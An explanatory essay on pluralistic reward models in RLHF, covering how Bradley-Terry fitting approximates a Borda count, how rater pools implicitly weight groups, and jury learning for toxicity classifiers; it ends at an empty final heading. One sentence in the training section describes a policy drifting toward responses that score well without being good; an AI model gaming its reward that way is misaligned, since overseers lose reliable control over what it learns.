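# Do pluralistic reward models remove rater bias or move the choice of whose judgements count?

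## What is a pluralistic reward model, and what is it meant to fix?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a request and a possible response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and other AI systems. The model learns from the judgements of raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers), most of whom are paid. Because the numbers reflect the raters' judgements, the finished system picks up their leanings as well as their good sense.

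A pluralistic reward model represents raters, or groups of raters, separately instead of averaging their judgements. A rule must then turn the separate judgements into a decision about which response is better. Supporters hope this will stop a small, unrepresentative group of raters from setting the behaviour of a system that very different people use. Critics answer that choosing that rule still requires deciding whose judgements count.

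### Training from human feedback

The training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early version, which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to requests, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each request. Each ranking gives a set of pairs in which one response is ranked above the other, so a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Using rankings for about 33,000 requests, the engineers trained a reward model to predict which response in a pair a contractor would choose.

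In the last stage, the AI model under training, called the policy, wrote answers to further requests. The policy assigns a probability to each possible response. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted probability towards answers with high scores. Because a reward model only approximates human judgement, a policy trained against it for long enough will drift towards responses that score well without being good. To limit this drift, engineers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting point.

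RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first pass over large amounts of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside imitation of example answers and training on problems whose solutions a program can check, and credits it mainly with shaping style and behaviour that is hard to specify. AI models now also supply much of the feedback that people once gave, but the question of whose judgements count remains. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when an AI judges responses against a written set of principles, somebody has to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them.

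### From choices to scores

Raters make choices, and training needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. To fit the model, engineers choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

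If 73 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting score for A is about one point higher than the score for B. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters lean mildly towards A, each with a 73% chance of picking it on a given day, or 73 firmly prefer A and 27 just as firmly prefer B. The formula suits the first case, in which the raters are interchangeable and their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared opinion. In the second case, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting a single score goes beyond estimation and combines conflicting preferences, with an effect close to that of the Borda count, an old voting method.

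The policy stage can then widen the gap. In the idealised case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. If two responses start out equally likely, A scores one point higher than B, and β is 5, training makes A about 148 times as likely as B. B, which 27 in 100 raters preferred, then appears in fewer than 1 in 100 answers.

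### Three meanings of "rater bias"

People who complain of rater bias may have quite different faults in mind, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

One complaint is that the rater pool, the people whose judgements enter the training set, does not match the people the system affects. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues add that OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and that the requests came from customers admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. To test whether the results carried over to other raters, they trained reward models on judgements from four-fifths of the contractors. The models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The drop is small, but all the contractors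 had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about people outside the pool.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) uses a collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, and reports large differences between the two groups on individual items. The two experts who judged an item also gave different answers from each other 50.1% of the time on a five-point scale.

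A second complaint is that ratings reflect raters' errors and habits. Raters get tired, click carelessly, and favour long answers, tidy formatting or flattery. Some have no opinion and answer only because the form requires it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that such answers are common on the value-laden questions that matter most for AI behaviour. In their tests, the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so they did not cancel out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

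The remaining disagreement is sincere. Two people read the same joke about a religion with equal care. One finds it harmless, and the other, who has heard it used as a taunt, finds it cruel. Each would give the same rating again next week. Neither has made a mistake, so "bias" is a poor word for their difference, but a reward model that averages their ratings will still favour whichever outlook is more common in the pool. Ouyang and colleagues saw this problem in their own data, where contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They suggested that when a text affects a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to raters from that group.

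Pluralistic methods are meant to handle sincere disagreement. They can only partly correct for a pool of raters that doesn't match the users. If a group makes up 5% of the raters and 20% of the users, a developer who has modelled the group separately can raise its weight, but can't do the same for people who were never asked. Separate modelling doesn't by itself correct raters' errors and habits, and it may do harm. If all the raters like long answers, all the modelled raters will too, and an accurate model of a careless rater preserves the carelessness as if it were a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore use pluralistic methods only on answers that have first passed consistency tests.

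When raters split evenly between A and B, every rater may be wavering, half may always choose A and half always B, or nobody may have a preference and the form forces a pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one anonymous forced choice per rater cannot distinguish these situations, however many raters take part. Asking each rater twice helps because it shows how often people disagree with their own earlier answers. If there are two firm camps, two different raters disagree half the time, but no rater changes their answer. If everyone wavers, a rater's two answers also differ half the time. The gap between the rate of disagreement among raters and the rate at which raters change their own answers therefore measures lasting disagreement. A "no preference" option is still necessary to find the people who had no view.

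Ordinary training data often lack both. Most InstructGPT comparisons have a label from only one contractor because of cost. A developer who records who gave each answer can still look for stable patterns across many comparisons, and *NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about raters' subpopulations to separate systematic disagreement from error. But stable patterns can also come from ambiguous instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will be consistent, yet clearer instructions might resolve their dispute. A developer who wants to preserve sincere disagreement must therefore first decide which disagreements are sincere.

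### Modelling raters separately

The simplest way to build the separate representations is to sort raters into groups, by demographic attributes or similar choices, and fit one reward model to each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that this relies on stable, coherent groups, which may not exist. It instead proposes learning a small set of reward functions, each representing an internally consistent viewpoint, whose combined outputs match the spread of human judgements.

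Another approach, used in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), models each rater individually without starting from scratch for each one. All raters share a few basic reward functions, and each rater has a personal mixture of them. Suppose there are two functions, one rewarding frankness and the other tact, and a blunt response scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second. A rater with a mixture of 70% frankness and 30% tact gives it 7, and a rater with the reverse mixture gives it 3. The mixture describes a rater's taste but does not determine how much that rater should count.

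*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) contrasts group and personal rewards with another family of models, which give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. These distributional models are a borderline case of pluralistic reward models, because a wide distribution can show that people disagree about a response without showing who holds which view.

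The word "pluralistic" also has a broader use, for the behaviour of a finished AI system. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- An Overton-pluralistic model, so named after the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable, sets out all the reasonable positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are.
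- A steerable model can answer faithfully from a perspective it has been given, such as a priority on access for people with limited mobility.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If the public divides 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so do the model's answers.

Some evidence suggests that common training methods work against the distributional form. Sorensen and colleagues gave survey questions to language models and their further-trained counterparts, then measured the distance between the distributions of the models' answers and people's answers, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For one version of Meta's LLaMA 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after the further training. The comparison does not isolate the reward model from other parts of the training, so it cannot show that averaging raters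 caused the change.

Matching the population as a whole may also be too weak a test. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. Someone must specify the groups and check each one to detect the error, so Wu and Bodhwani treat "whose preferences define success?" as a separate question from what kind of pluralism a system should show.

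### Combining them again

Training one policy for everybody with separate reward models requires an aggregation rule that combines their judgements to determine which response to favour. Three kinds of rule recur in the literature. With a jury, the developer chooses a set of modelled raters whose predicted judgements determine an output's score. Mixture weights give each group's reward a fixed share in a weighted average. The max-min rule selects the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible.

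An invented example shows how much depends on this step. Two groups of raters judge two responses, and the modelled scores are exactly right. The first group gives response A a 9 and the second gives it a 2; both give response B a 5. With equal weights, A wins by 5.5 to 5. If the second group's weight rises to 60%, B wins by 5 to 4.8. B also wins under the max-min rule, because its lowest score is 5 and A's is 2. If a jury of twelve decides by median score, A wins when eight members come from the first group, and B wins when eight come from the second. Better data about the raters would not settle the choice between A and B, because the scores are already accurate.

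Critics generalise from cases like this. They argue that pluralistic methods move the value judgement about whose views count rather than remove it. The judgement is then made in choosing the jury, setting the weights, deciding to put the worst-off group first, or defining the groups. We can call this the relocation claim. Ouyang and colleagues raised a similar worry when they suggested models that could be conditioned on the preferences of different groups, warning that hard decisions would remain about whose preferences to use. Sorensen and colleagues, who favour juries, list how to choose the jurors as a problem that still needs research.

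Pluralistic methods could be worth having even if they only move the choice of whose judgements count. An ordinary reward model settles that choice through hiring, instructions and the fitting of a formula, where few people would look. A pluralistic model can express it as an explicit weight, such as 60%, which people can at least dispute. The practical questions are how much unfairness is removed by modelling raters separately, how much the result still depends on the weights, and whether developers, users or the public could set those weights in a way that the people affected would have reason to accept.

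## How does an ordinary reward model already weight its raters?

An ordinary reward model has no setting for how much each rater counts. Engineers fit it to everyone's comparisons at once, usually without identifying the raters. The result is close to a Borda count, and under ideal conditions the model ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. Under this rule, each group of raters has a weight that depends on who is hired, how tasks are allocated and which responses are compared. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that many machine-learning systems combine people's preferences this way without anyone examining the rule as a value judgement.

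### Three responses and two groups

Suppose a request has three possible responses, A, B and C. 70% of the population would score them 1, 0.6 and 0, and the other 30% would score them 0, 0.5 and 1. Raters see two responses at a time and always pick the one they would score higher, without recording the scores themselves.

If the rater pool mirrors the population, A beats each of B and C in 70% of comparisons, and B beats C in 70%. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. A's score is 0.7, B's is 0.5 because it beats C 70% of the time and A 30% of the time, and C's is 0.3.

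| Response | Majority's score | Minority's score | Borda score, pool 70% majority | Borda score, pool 40% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the last column, recruiters hire a pool in which the majority group supplies only 40% of the raters. C now wins with 0.6, although nobody has changed their mind.

Both groups rank B between A and C, so its Borda score is 0.5 whatever the mix of raters. A's score equals the majority group's share of the pool, and C's equals the minority's. One of these shares is always at least 0.5, so B never wins and ties only when the pool is evenly split.

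### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The link between Borda scores and reward models comes from a short piece of calculus. Write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, d for the difference between two fitted scores, and P for the share of raters who actually choose the first response. Training minimises the loss

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d))

added up over all pairs. The slope of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − P, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Raising the score of a response y raises d in every pair where y comes first, so the slope of the total loss with respect to r(y) is the sum of these errors over all y's rivals. At the best fit that slope is zero, which means that

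average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. Counting a comparison of each response with itself as a tie adds a half to both sides. This leaves the order of the Borda scores unchanged and means that every response is compared with the same list. The left-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

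In the example with a 70% majority, the best fit puts A about 0.58 points above B, and B the same distance above C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 64% of the time and C 76% of the time. The true figure is 70% in both cases, but the condition only requires the average of the two predictions to be right, and it is. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 5, as in the earlier illustration of policy training, the finished system gives A in about 94% of its answers and C in about 0.3%, although 30% of people like C best.

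Halpern and colleagues trace the averaging identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that a single set of scores generated the outcomes. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues linked Zermelo's ranking to Borda voting, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat a rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects a comparison but is not given to the reward model. In a small simulation with known preferences, their fitted scores closely matched the Borda count but differed from the average of the underlying scores.

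Raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a pool is 60% majority and 40% minority, and A would normally win with a Borda score of 0.6. If the minority raters all pretend to prefer B to C, B beats C every time and beats A 40% of the time. B's score rises to 0.7, so B wins and the minority gets its second choice instead of its last. This requires coordination and a good guess about what other raters will do, so it may be rare among paid contractors. Siththaranjan and colleagues nevertheless regard the incentive as a weakness of deployed systems.

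The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a separate adjustable score for every response. Real reward models are neural networks that score all responses with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response above another that every rater prefers, because a single set of feature weights has to serve all the comparisons. Borda count never contradicts a unanimous preference, so the theorem only approximates how real systems behave, and their departures from it are not necessarily fairer.

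*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* reports a proof that Borda count still fails key requirements of social choice theory when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Skipping the reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, and a response's implied score depends on the proportion by which training raises its probability. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, these implied scores also follow the Borda order.

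### Taking the majority label first

The voting rule changes if several raters judge each pair of responses and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, a practice that Halpern and colleagues find in many prominent projects. Each response then wins or loses each pairing outright, and the fitted scores rank responses by the number of pairings they win, which is the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend keeping only the majority verdict because it guarantees that a response that beats every other by majority vote ranks first.

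Borda count gives no such guarantee. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two. Borda count therefore selects red, although three of the five people like blue best. Blue wins under Copeland because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

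However, Copeland disadvantages minorities because its scores don't reflect their size. In the example of A, B and C, A wins two pairings, B one and C none whether the majority group makes up 51% of the pool or 99%. Borda count also picks A in both cases, but the gaps between its scores reflect the size of the minority. At 51%, A scores 0.51 and C scores 0.49. Taking majority labels removes that information before training starts.

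It may also leave the size of the gaps undetermined. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, point out that when all the labels for a pair agree, no finite difference in scores fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The difference then depends on something else, such as a penalty on large scores or when engineers stop training. They also argue more broadly that choosing a training loss amounts to choosing a voting rule, and they construct losses that approximate several of these rules.

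Most training data, like InstructGPT's, have only one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why RLHF works well in practice, because training will find any response that beats all the others in the recorded labels. But each label records only one rater's judgement. Suppose three raters, drawn at random from the 70–30 pool, each judge one of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons 49% of the time, B 21% and C 9%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the labels form a cycle with no winner. The outcome for a single request therefore depends heavily on which rater happened to judge which pair. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the match with Copeland largely incidental.

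### Where the weights come from

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference as a weighted sum:

P(y beats z) = sum over groups u of η(u) × P_u(y beats z)

Here P_u is the win rate within group u, and η(u) is the probability that a comparison comes from that group. A reward model trained on pooled data is fitted only to the left-hand side. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward, and the bound grows as the group's share falls. They also trained a language model on simulated preferences about film reviews, in which a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The trained model produced very positive text without favouring brevity.

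The weight η(u) is a group's share of comparisons, which need not match its share of people. If 70 majority raters each complete 20 comparisons and 30 minority raters each complete 70, the majority supplies 1,400 of the 3,500 comparisons, or 40%. C wins, as it did when recruiters hired a different pool, even though these raters mirror the population exactly. A developer who reports only the raters' demographics would miss this. The weights can also vary by subject, for example if one group handles most of the medical requests and another most of the political ones.

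An ordinary reward model also weights the instructions its raters were given. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% with only the harmlessness labels and 25.1% with both. The harmlessness model was nearly useless for judging helpfulness on ordinary requests, where it agreed with raters 49.5% of the time. Mixing the two sets of labels equally therefore set a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and a different mixture would probably have set a different one.

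The choice of responses to compare also affects whose preferences prevail, though this is easier to overlook because the choice seems to have nothing to do with people. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating the responses it is compared with, so it depends on which responses those are. In the example of five people and three colours, if red and blue are drawn for comparison equally often, blue wins when green makes up less than a fifth of the draws. Above a fifth, red wins, because everyone prefers red to green and those wins raise red's average.

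In RLHF, a language model usually writes the responses, and it may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues discuss a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone must still specify which responses count as near-duplicates.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, in which raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. The reversal occurs even with unlimited comparisons.

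They found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning, then treated the possible answers as competing responses. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Changing the sampling to move a fifth of the probability between answers ranked a different answer first. They selected this question, and the scores depend on an assumed model of choice, so the result shows that the problem can arise with real opinions but gives little evidence of how often it does.

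Leaving some pairs out of the comparison data can decide whose ranking prevails. Suppose a third of raters rank response X above Y above Z, a third rank Y above Z above X, and a third rank Z above X above Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. With complete data, the three responses tie. If nobody compares X with Z, the fitted order is X, Y, Z, which is the first group's ranking. If nobody compares X with Y, the fitted order is Y, Z, X, which is the second group's. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle like this to argue that RLHF's results are sensitive to which comparisons are in the data set.

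### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A developer might prefer to choose the response with the highest average score across the people it affects, instead of using Borda count. In the original example, with a 70% majority, the averages are 0.7 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.3 for C, so the pooled model happens to choose correctly by this standard. In an evenly split population, B has the highest average, at 0.55 against 0.5 for each of the others, but the comparisons produce a three-way tie.

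The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority's score for B were 0.95 instead of 0.6, and the minority's 0.9 instead of 0.5. B would then average 0.935 in the 70–30 population, and nearly everyone would consider it excellent. But every rater would still make the same choices, so A would still win.

No training method can recover the missing information from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses and two equally common types of rater. Everyone scores the first response 0. In one case, the two types score the second response 3 and −1, for an average of 1. In the other, they score it 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Half the raters choose the second response in both cases, so the data are identical and any method must give the same answer in both, even though that answer is wrong in one of them.

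That proof assumes that raters always pick the response they score higher. Shirali and colleagues show that even when raters waver, so that a person who barely prefers A sometimes chooses B, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Their result holds when there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with the difference in scores. Mild agreement and a sharp split can produce the same win rate while their average rewards favor opposite responses. Halpern and colleagues note one exception, in which the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its lead in score, but the Bradley-Terry curve is not linear.

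Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the other users can afford college. Pooled comparisons count one group's preference against the other's, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

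The average is not obviously the right target, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to serve whichever people hold the most extreme preferences. Averaging assumes that a point on one person's scale means the same as a point on another's. Shirali and colleagues defend the plain average with a moral argument, that any other fixed weighting would count people unequally. Whoever is right, the impossibility result shows that a developer who wants the average cannot get it by pooling anonymous comparisons.

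None of this need matter when the raters have similar tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Borda count and the average rank responses in the same order if the variation around each response's average is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. Random error might meet that condition, but disagreement about religion or politics probably doesn't, because it is concentrated on particular responses.

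Knowing who gave which answer helps correct for differences between raters. If the data include pairs of comparisons from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much users differ and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of user labels every pair, they can learn the policy that is best on average, but their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no direct method of this kind can make consistent use of the rest, and conclude that developers must train individualised reward models to avoid wasting those pairs.

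Pluralistic reward models would replace weights that already exist. In the example, the minority has 30% of the weight if the pool mirrors the population and everyone does equal work, and 60% if its members complete more of the tasks, whether or not anyone intended it. A jury or a mixture has to be judged against those weights, because the reward model always weighted its raters somehow.

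## Does choosing a jury of modelled raters remove the bias?

Jury learning lets a developer name the kinds of people who should decide, instead of accepting the weights that come with the rater pool. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Jury Learning* for any task on which raters disagree, and demonstrated it on software that flags toxic comments on social media. The developer fills twelve seats with, say, six women and six men, and the system predicts how such a jury would judge each comment. The method predicts the judgements of minority raters much better than a pooled model does. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the jury.

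Their data came from 17,280 raters, who judged 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time, so the labels from any classifier trained on the data will match some raters' judgements and contradict others.

### How the jury reaches a verdict

The system first predicts how each rater would score a comment. Gordon and colleagues compare this to recommending films, where a service predicts a viewer's rating from their history and the ratings of similar viewers. But a new comment has no ratings, so the system must also use the comment's text.

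A language model converts the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content. The system learns a second list for each rater, and a third for the groups the rater belongs to, such as race, gender and political affiliation. A neural network combines the three lists and predicts the rater's score. The group list helps when a rater has judged only a few comments, and the rater's own list captures how that person differs from others in the same groups.

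The developer then describes who should fill each of the twelve seats. A description can be as broad as "Black" or as narrow as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The software draws matching raters at random from the pool and averages their predicted scores. It repeats this many times (100 in the experiments) and takes the median of the jury averages as the verdict, so a few badly modelled raters have little effect. If the network's predictions for a whole group are wrong in the same direction, every jury with members of that group repeats the error, and taking the median does not remove it.

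Suppose the system predicts an average score of 1.4 among women and 0.7 among men for some comment, and the site removes anything that scores 1 or more. Two juries that differ by one seat reach opposite verdicts:

- Six women and six men: (6 × 1.4 + 6 × 0.7) / 12 = 1.05, so the comment is toxic.
- Five women and seven men: (5 × 1.4 + 7 × 0.7) / 12 = 0.99, so it is not.

The predictions are the same in both cases, so making them more accurate would not tell the developer which jury to use.

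These verdicts are also less certain than they look, because people within each group differ. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 within each group, the average scores of separate juries have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Roughly 58% of juries with six women would then call the comment toxic, compared with 49% of juries with five. Drawing another 100 juries with five women would reverse their verdict about four times in ten. The software shows the developer what share of juries fell on each side, so the developer can see when a result is close, but a site that acts only on the median will treat a close result like any other.

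Averaging the jurors' scores is itself a choice, and it can conceal strong objections. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies. On a scale from 0 to 4, four men rated its offensiveness 1, 1, 2 and 2, and four women rated it 0, 0, 2 and 4. Both groups average 1.5, so swapping the men for the women would leave a jury's average unchanged, even though one woman found the comment very offensive and no man did.

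### Juries that change with the comment

A developer may want different jurors for different subjects. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, six seats stay fixed and the other six depend on the text. Those six go to women if the post contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Their sample code checks for "#blm" only if "#metoo" is missing, so when a post has both tags, all six go to women and none are reserved for Black jurors. The code is only an illustration and would be easy to change, but the programmer would still have to decide how to divide the six seats between the two groups.

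In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) object that the person choosing the jury may not recognise which group a comment targets, or may pick jurors who confirm their own opinion. Their model instead predicts the targeted group from the text, then predicts how raters from that group would score the comment. Its error in predicting those raters' combined judgement was 22% lower than that of a model that ignores who is rating.

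No one has to pick a jury for each comment under this system, but its designers have already decided that the targeted group's view deserves special attention. Fleisig and colleagues defend that decision by arguing that members of the group bear the harm and usually know most about it. This moral argument is strong for slurs but harder to apply when a comment targets two groups that disagree. The system can name several groups and include raters from any of them. In Gordon and colleagues' test data, women outnumber Black raters by almost four to one, so if a comment targeted both groups, a plain average over everyone included would give women most of the weight.

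Jury learning also offers a way to check how much a verdict depends on the seats. The software searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the outcome. If group k has p_k seats now and p*_k seats after the change, it minimises

sum over groups k of (p_k − p*_k)²

subject to three conditions: the seats still add up to twelve, no group has a negative number, and the new average falls on the other side of the threshold. Going from five women and seven men to six of each changes both counts by one, for a total of 2. A user who learns that one seat would have saved a post has good reason to question the jury. If no possible jury would have saved it, arguing about the seats is pointless.

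The "smallest" change is the one with the lowest sum of squared changes in each group's seats. Moving two seats from one group to another scores 2² + 2² = 8. Taking one seat from each of two groups and giving one to each of two others also moves two seats but scores only 4. The search therefore favours changes that spread across many groups, and a different formula could produce a different jury.

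### How well the system predicts its jurors

Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 comments it had not seen. They compared it with a pooled model, which makes one prediction per comment regardless of who is rating. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, in points on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Pooled model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
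| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The pooled model's error was 0.29 points higher for Black raters than for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced the difference to 0.03. It therefore corrects most of a bias in the pooled model, which misrepresented some groups much more than others. It also makes it more useful to reserve seats for particular groups, since a seat for a Black juror achieves little if the system cannot predict what Black raters think.

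Most of the improvement came from information about individuals. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for 0.09 of the 0.29-point reduction in error. A juror's predicted vote therefore depends heavily on which member of the group the software draws, and demographic categories may not be the best way to choose jurors.

Later results for these predictions are mixed. Fleisig and colleagues used the same collection of comments and did slightly better with demographic information alone, with an error of 0.77. But when they added an identifier for each rater, their error was 0.80, well above the 0.61 that Gordon and colleagues achieved. They suspect that their language model makes poor use of identifiers. Their lowest error, 0.69, came from combining demographics with survey answers about raters' experiences and opinions of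 online content.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning and tested it on five data sets. It often came second among the methods they compared, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, which Gordon and colleagues had used to demonstrate it. Only 40% of the raters in that test had also appeared in the training data, compared with 85% to 92% in the other four, so jury learning may work less well for raters who are not in its training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' own model did better than jury learning on the same split.

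A developer without ratings from real members of a group might ask a language model to rate as a member of that group instead. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 models this way on judgements of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without demographic instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group moved its ratings towards the real judgements of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. For the Reddit comment above, one model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", the rating that two of the four women gave.

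Xu and colleagues report somewhat more favourable results. In their tests, the errors of prompted models were generally no larger for minority groups than for others, with a few exceptions. They measured the size of the error, while Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether the demographic instruction made it smaller or larger. A prompted juror could therefore be about equally inaccurate for every group and still be less accurate for minorities than the same model without the prompt. Xu and colleagues still advise against using such ratings as a substitute for people's judgements.

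### The juries that moderators chose

To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit. Each saw sample comments from an imaginary platform and filled a jury's twelve seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, because two participants had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

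The rater pool was 74% White. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share of the pool, or about nine seats in twelve instead of three. Non-binary jurors had 31.5 times their share. The balance between liberals and conservatives barely differed from the pool's. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

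"Equal representation" can mean giving every group the same number of seats or giving every person the same chance of a seat. In Gordon and colleagues' test data, 9,087 raters were White and 424 were Hispanic. If each group had one seat, each Hispanic rater would sit on about 21 times as many juries as each White rater. Someone who wants to stop a majority from overruling everyone else might welcome that, but someone who thinks every rater should count equally would object. The form may also have influenced the answers, because it offered seven options for race, and a moderator trying to include all of them would use more than half the seats.

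The pool still limited the result. The researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the seat descriptions because the data had too few people who matched them.

The moderators' juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the pooled model's decisions, but their greater diversity may not explain all of these reversals. The juries had a more diverse mix of raters than the pool, and their model also predicted individuals more accurately. Suppose the cutoff is 1 and the pooled model gives a comment 0.95. A jury with the same mix of raters as the pool, modelled individually, might score it 1.02, and the moderator's jury might score it 1.10. The decision would have flipped even without a change in the mix of raters.

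Better prediction alone made a considerable difference in another part of the study. For 550 comments with ratings from ten people, the researchers used those ten as the jury, so nobody chose its members. Jury learning predicted their average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model's predictions of average ratings. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would need to run the individual model twice, once with the pool's proportions and once with the moderators' chosen juries, and count the differences.

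Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts reversed, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Changing the jury's makeup should matter most for these divisive comments, but a single prediction for everybody is also likely to be furthest from many people's views on them.

### Who should choose the jurors?

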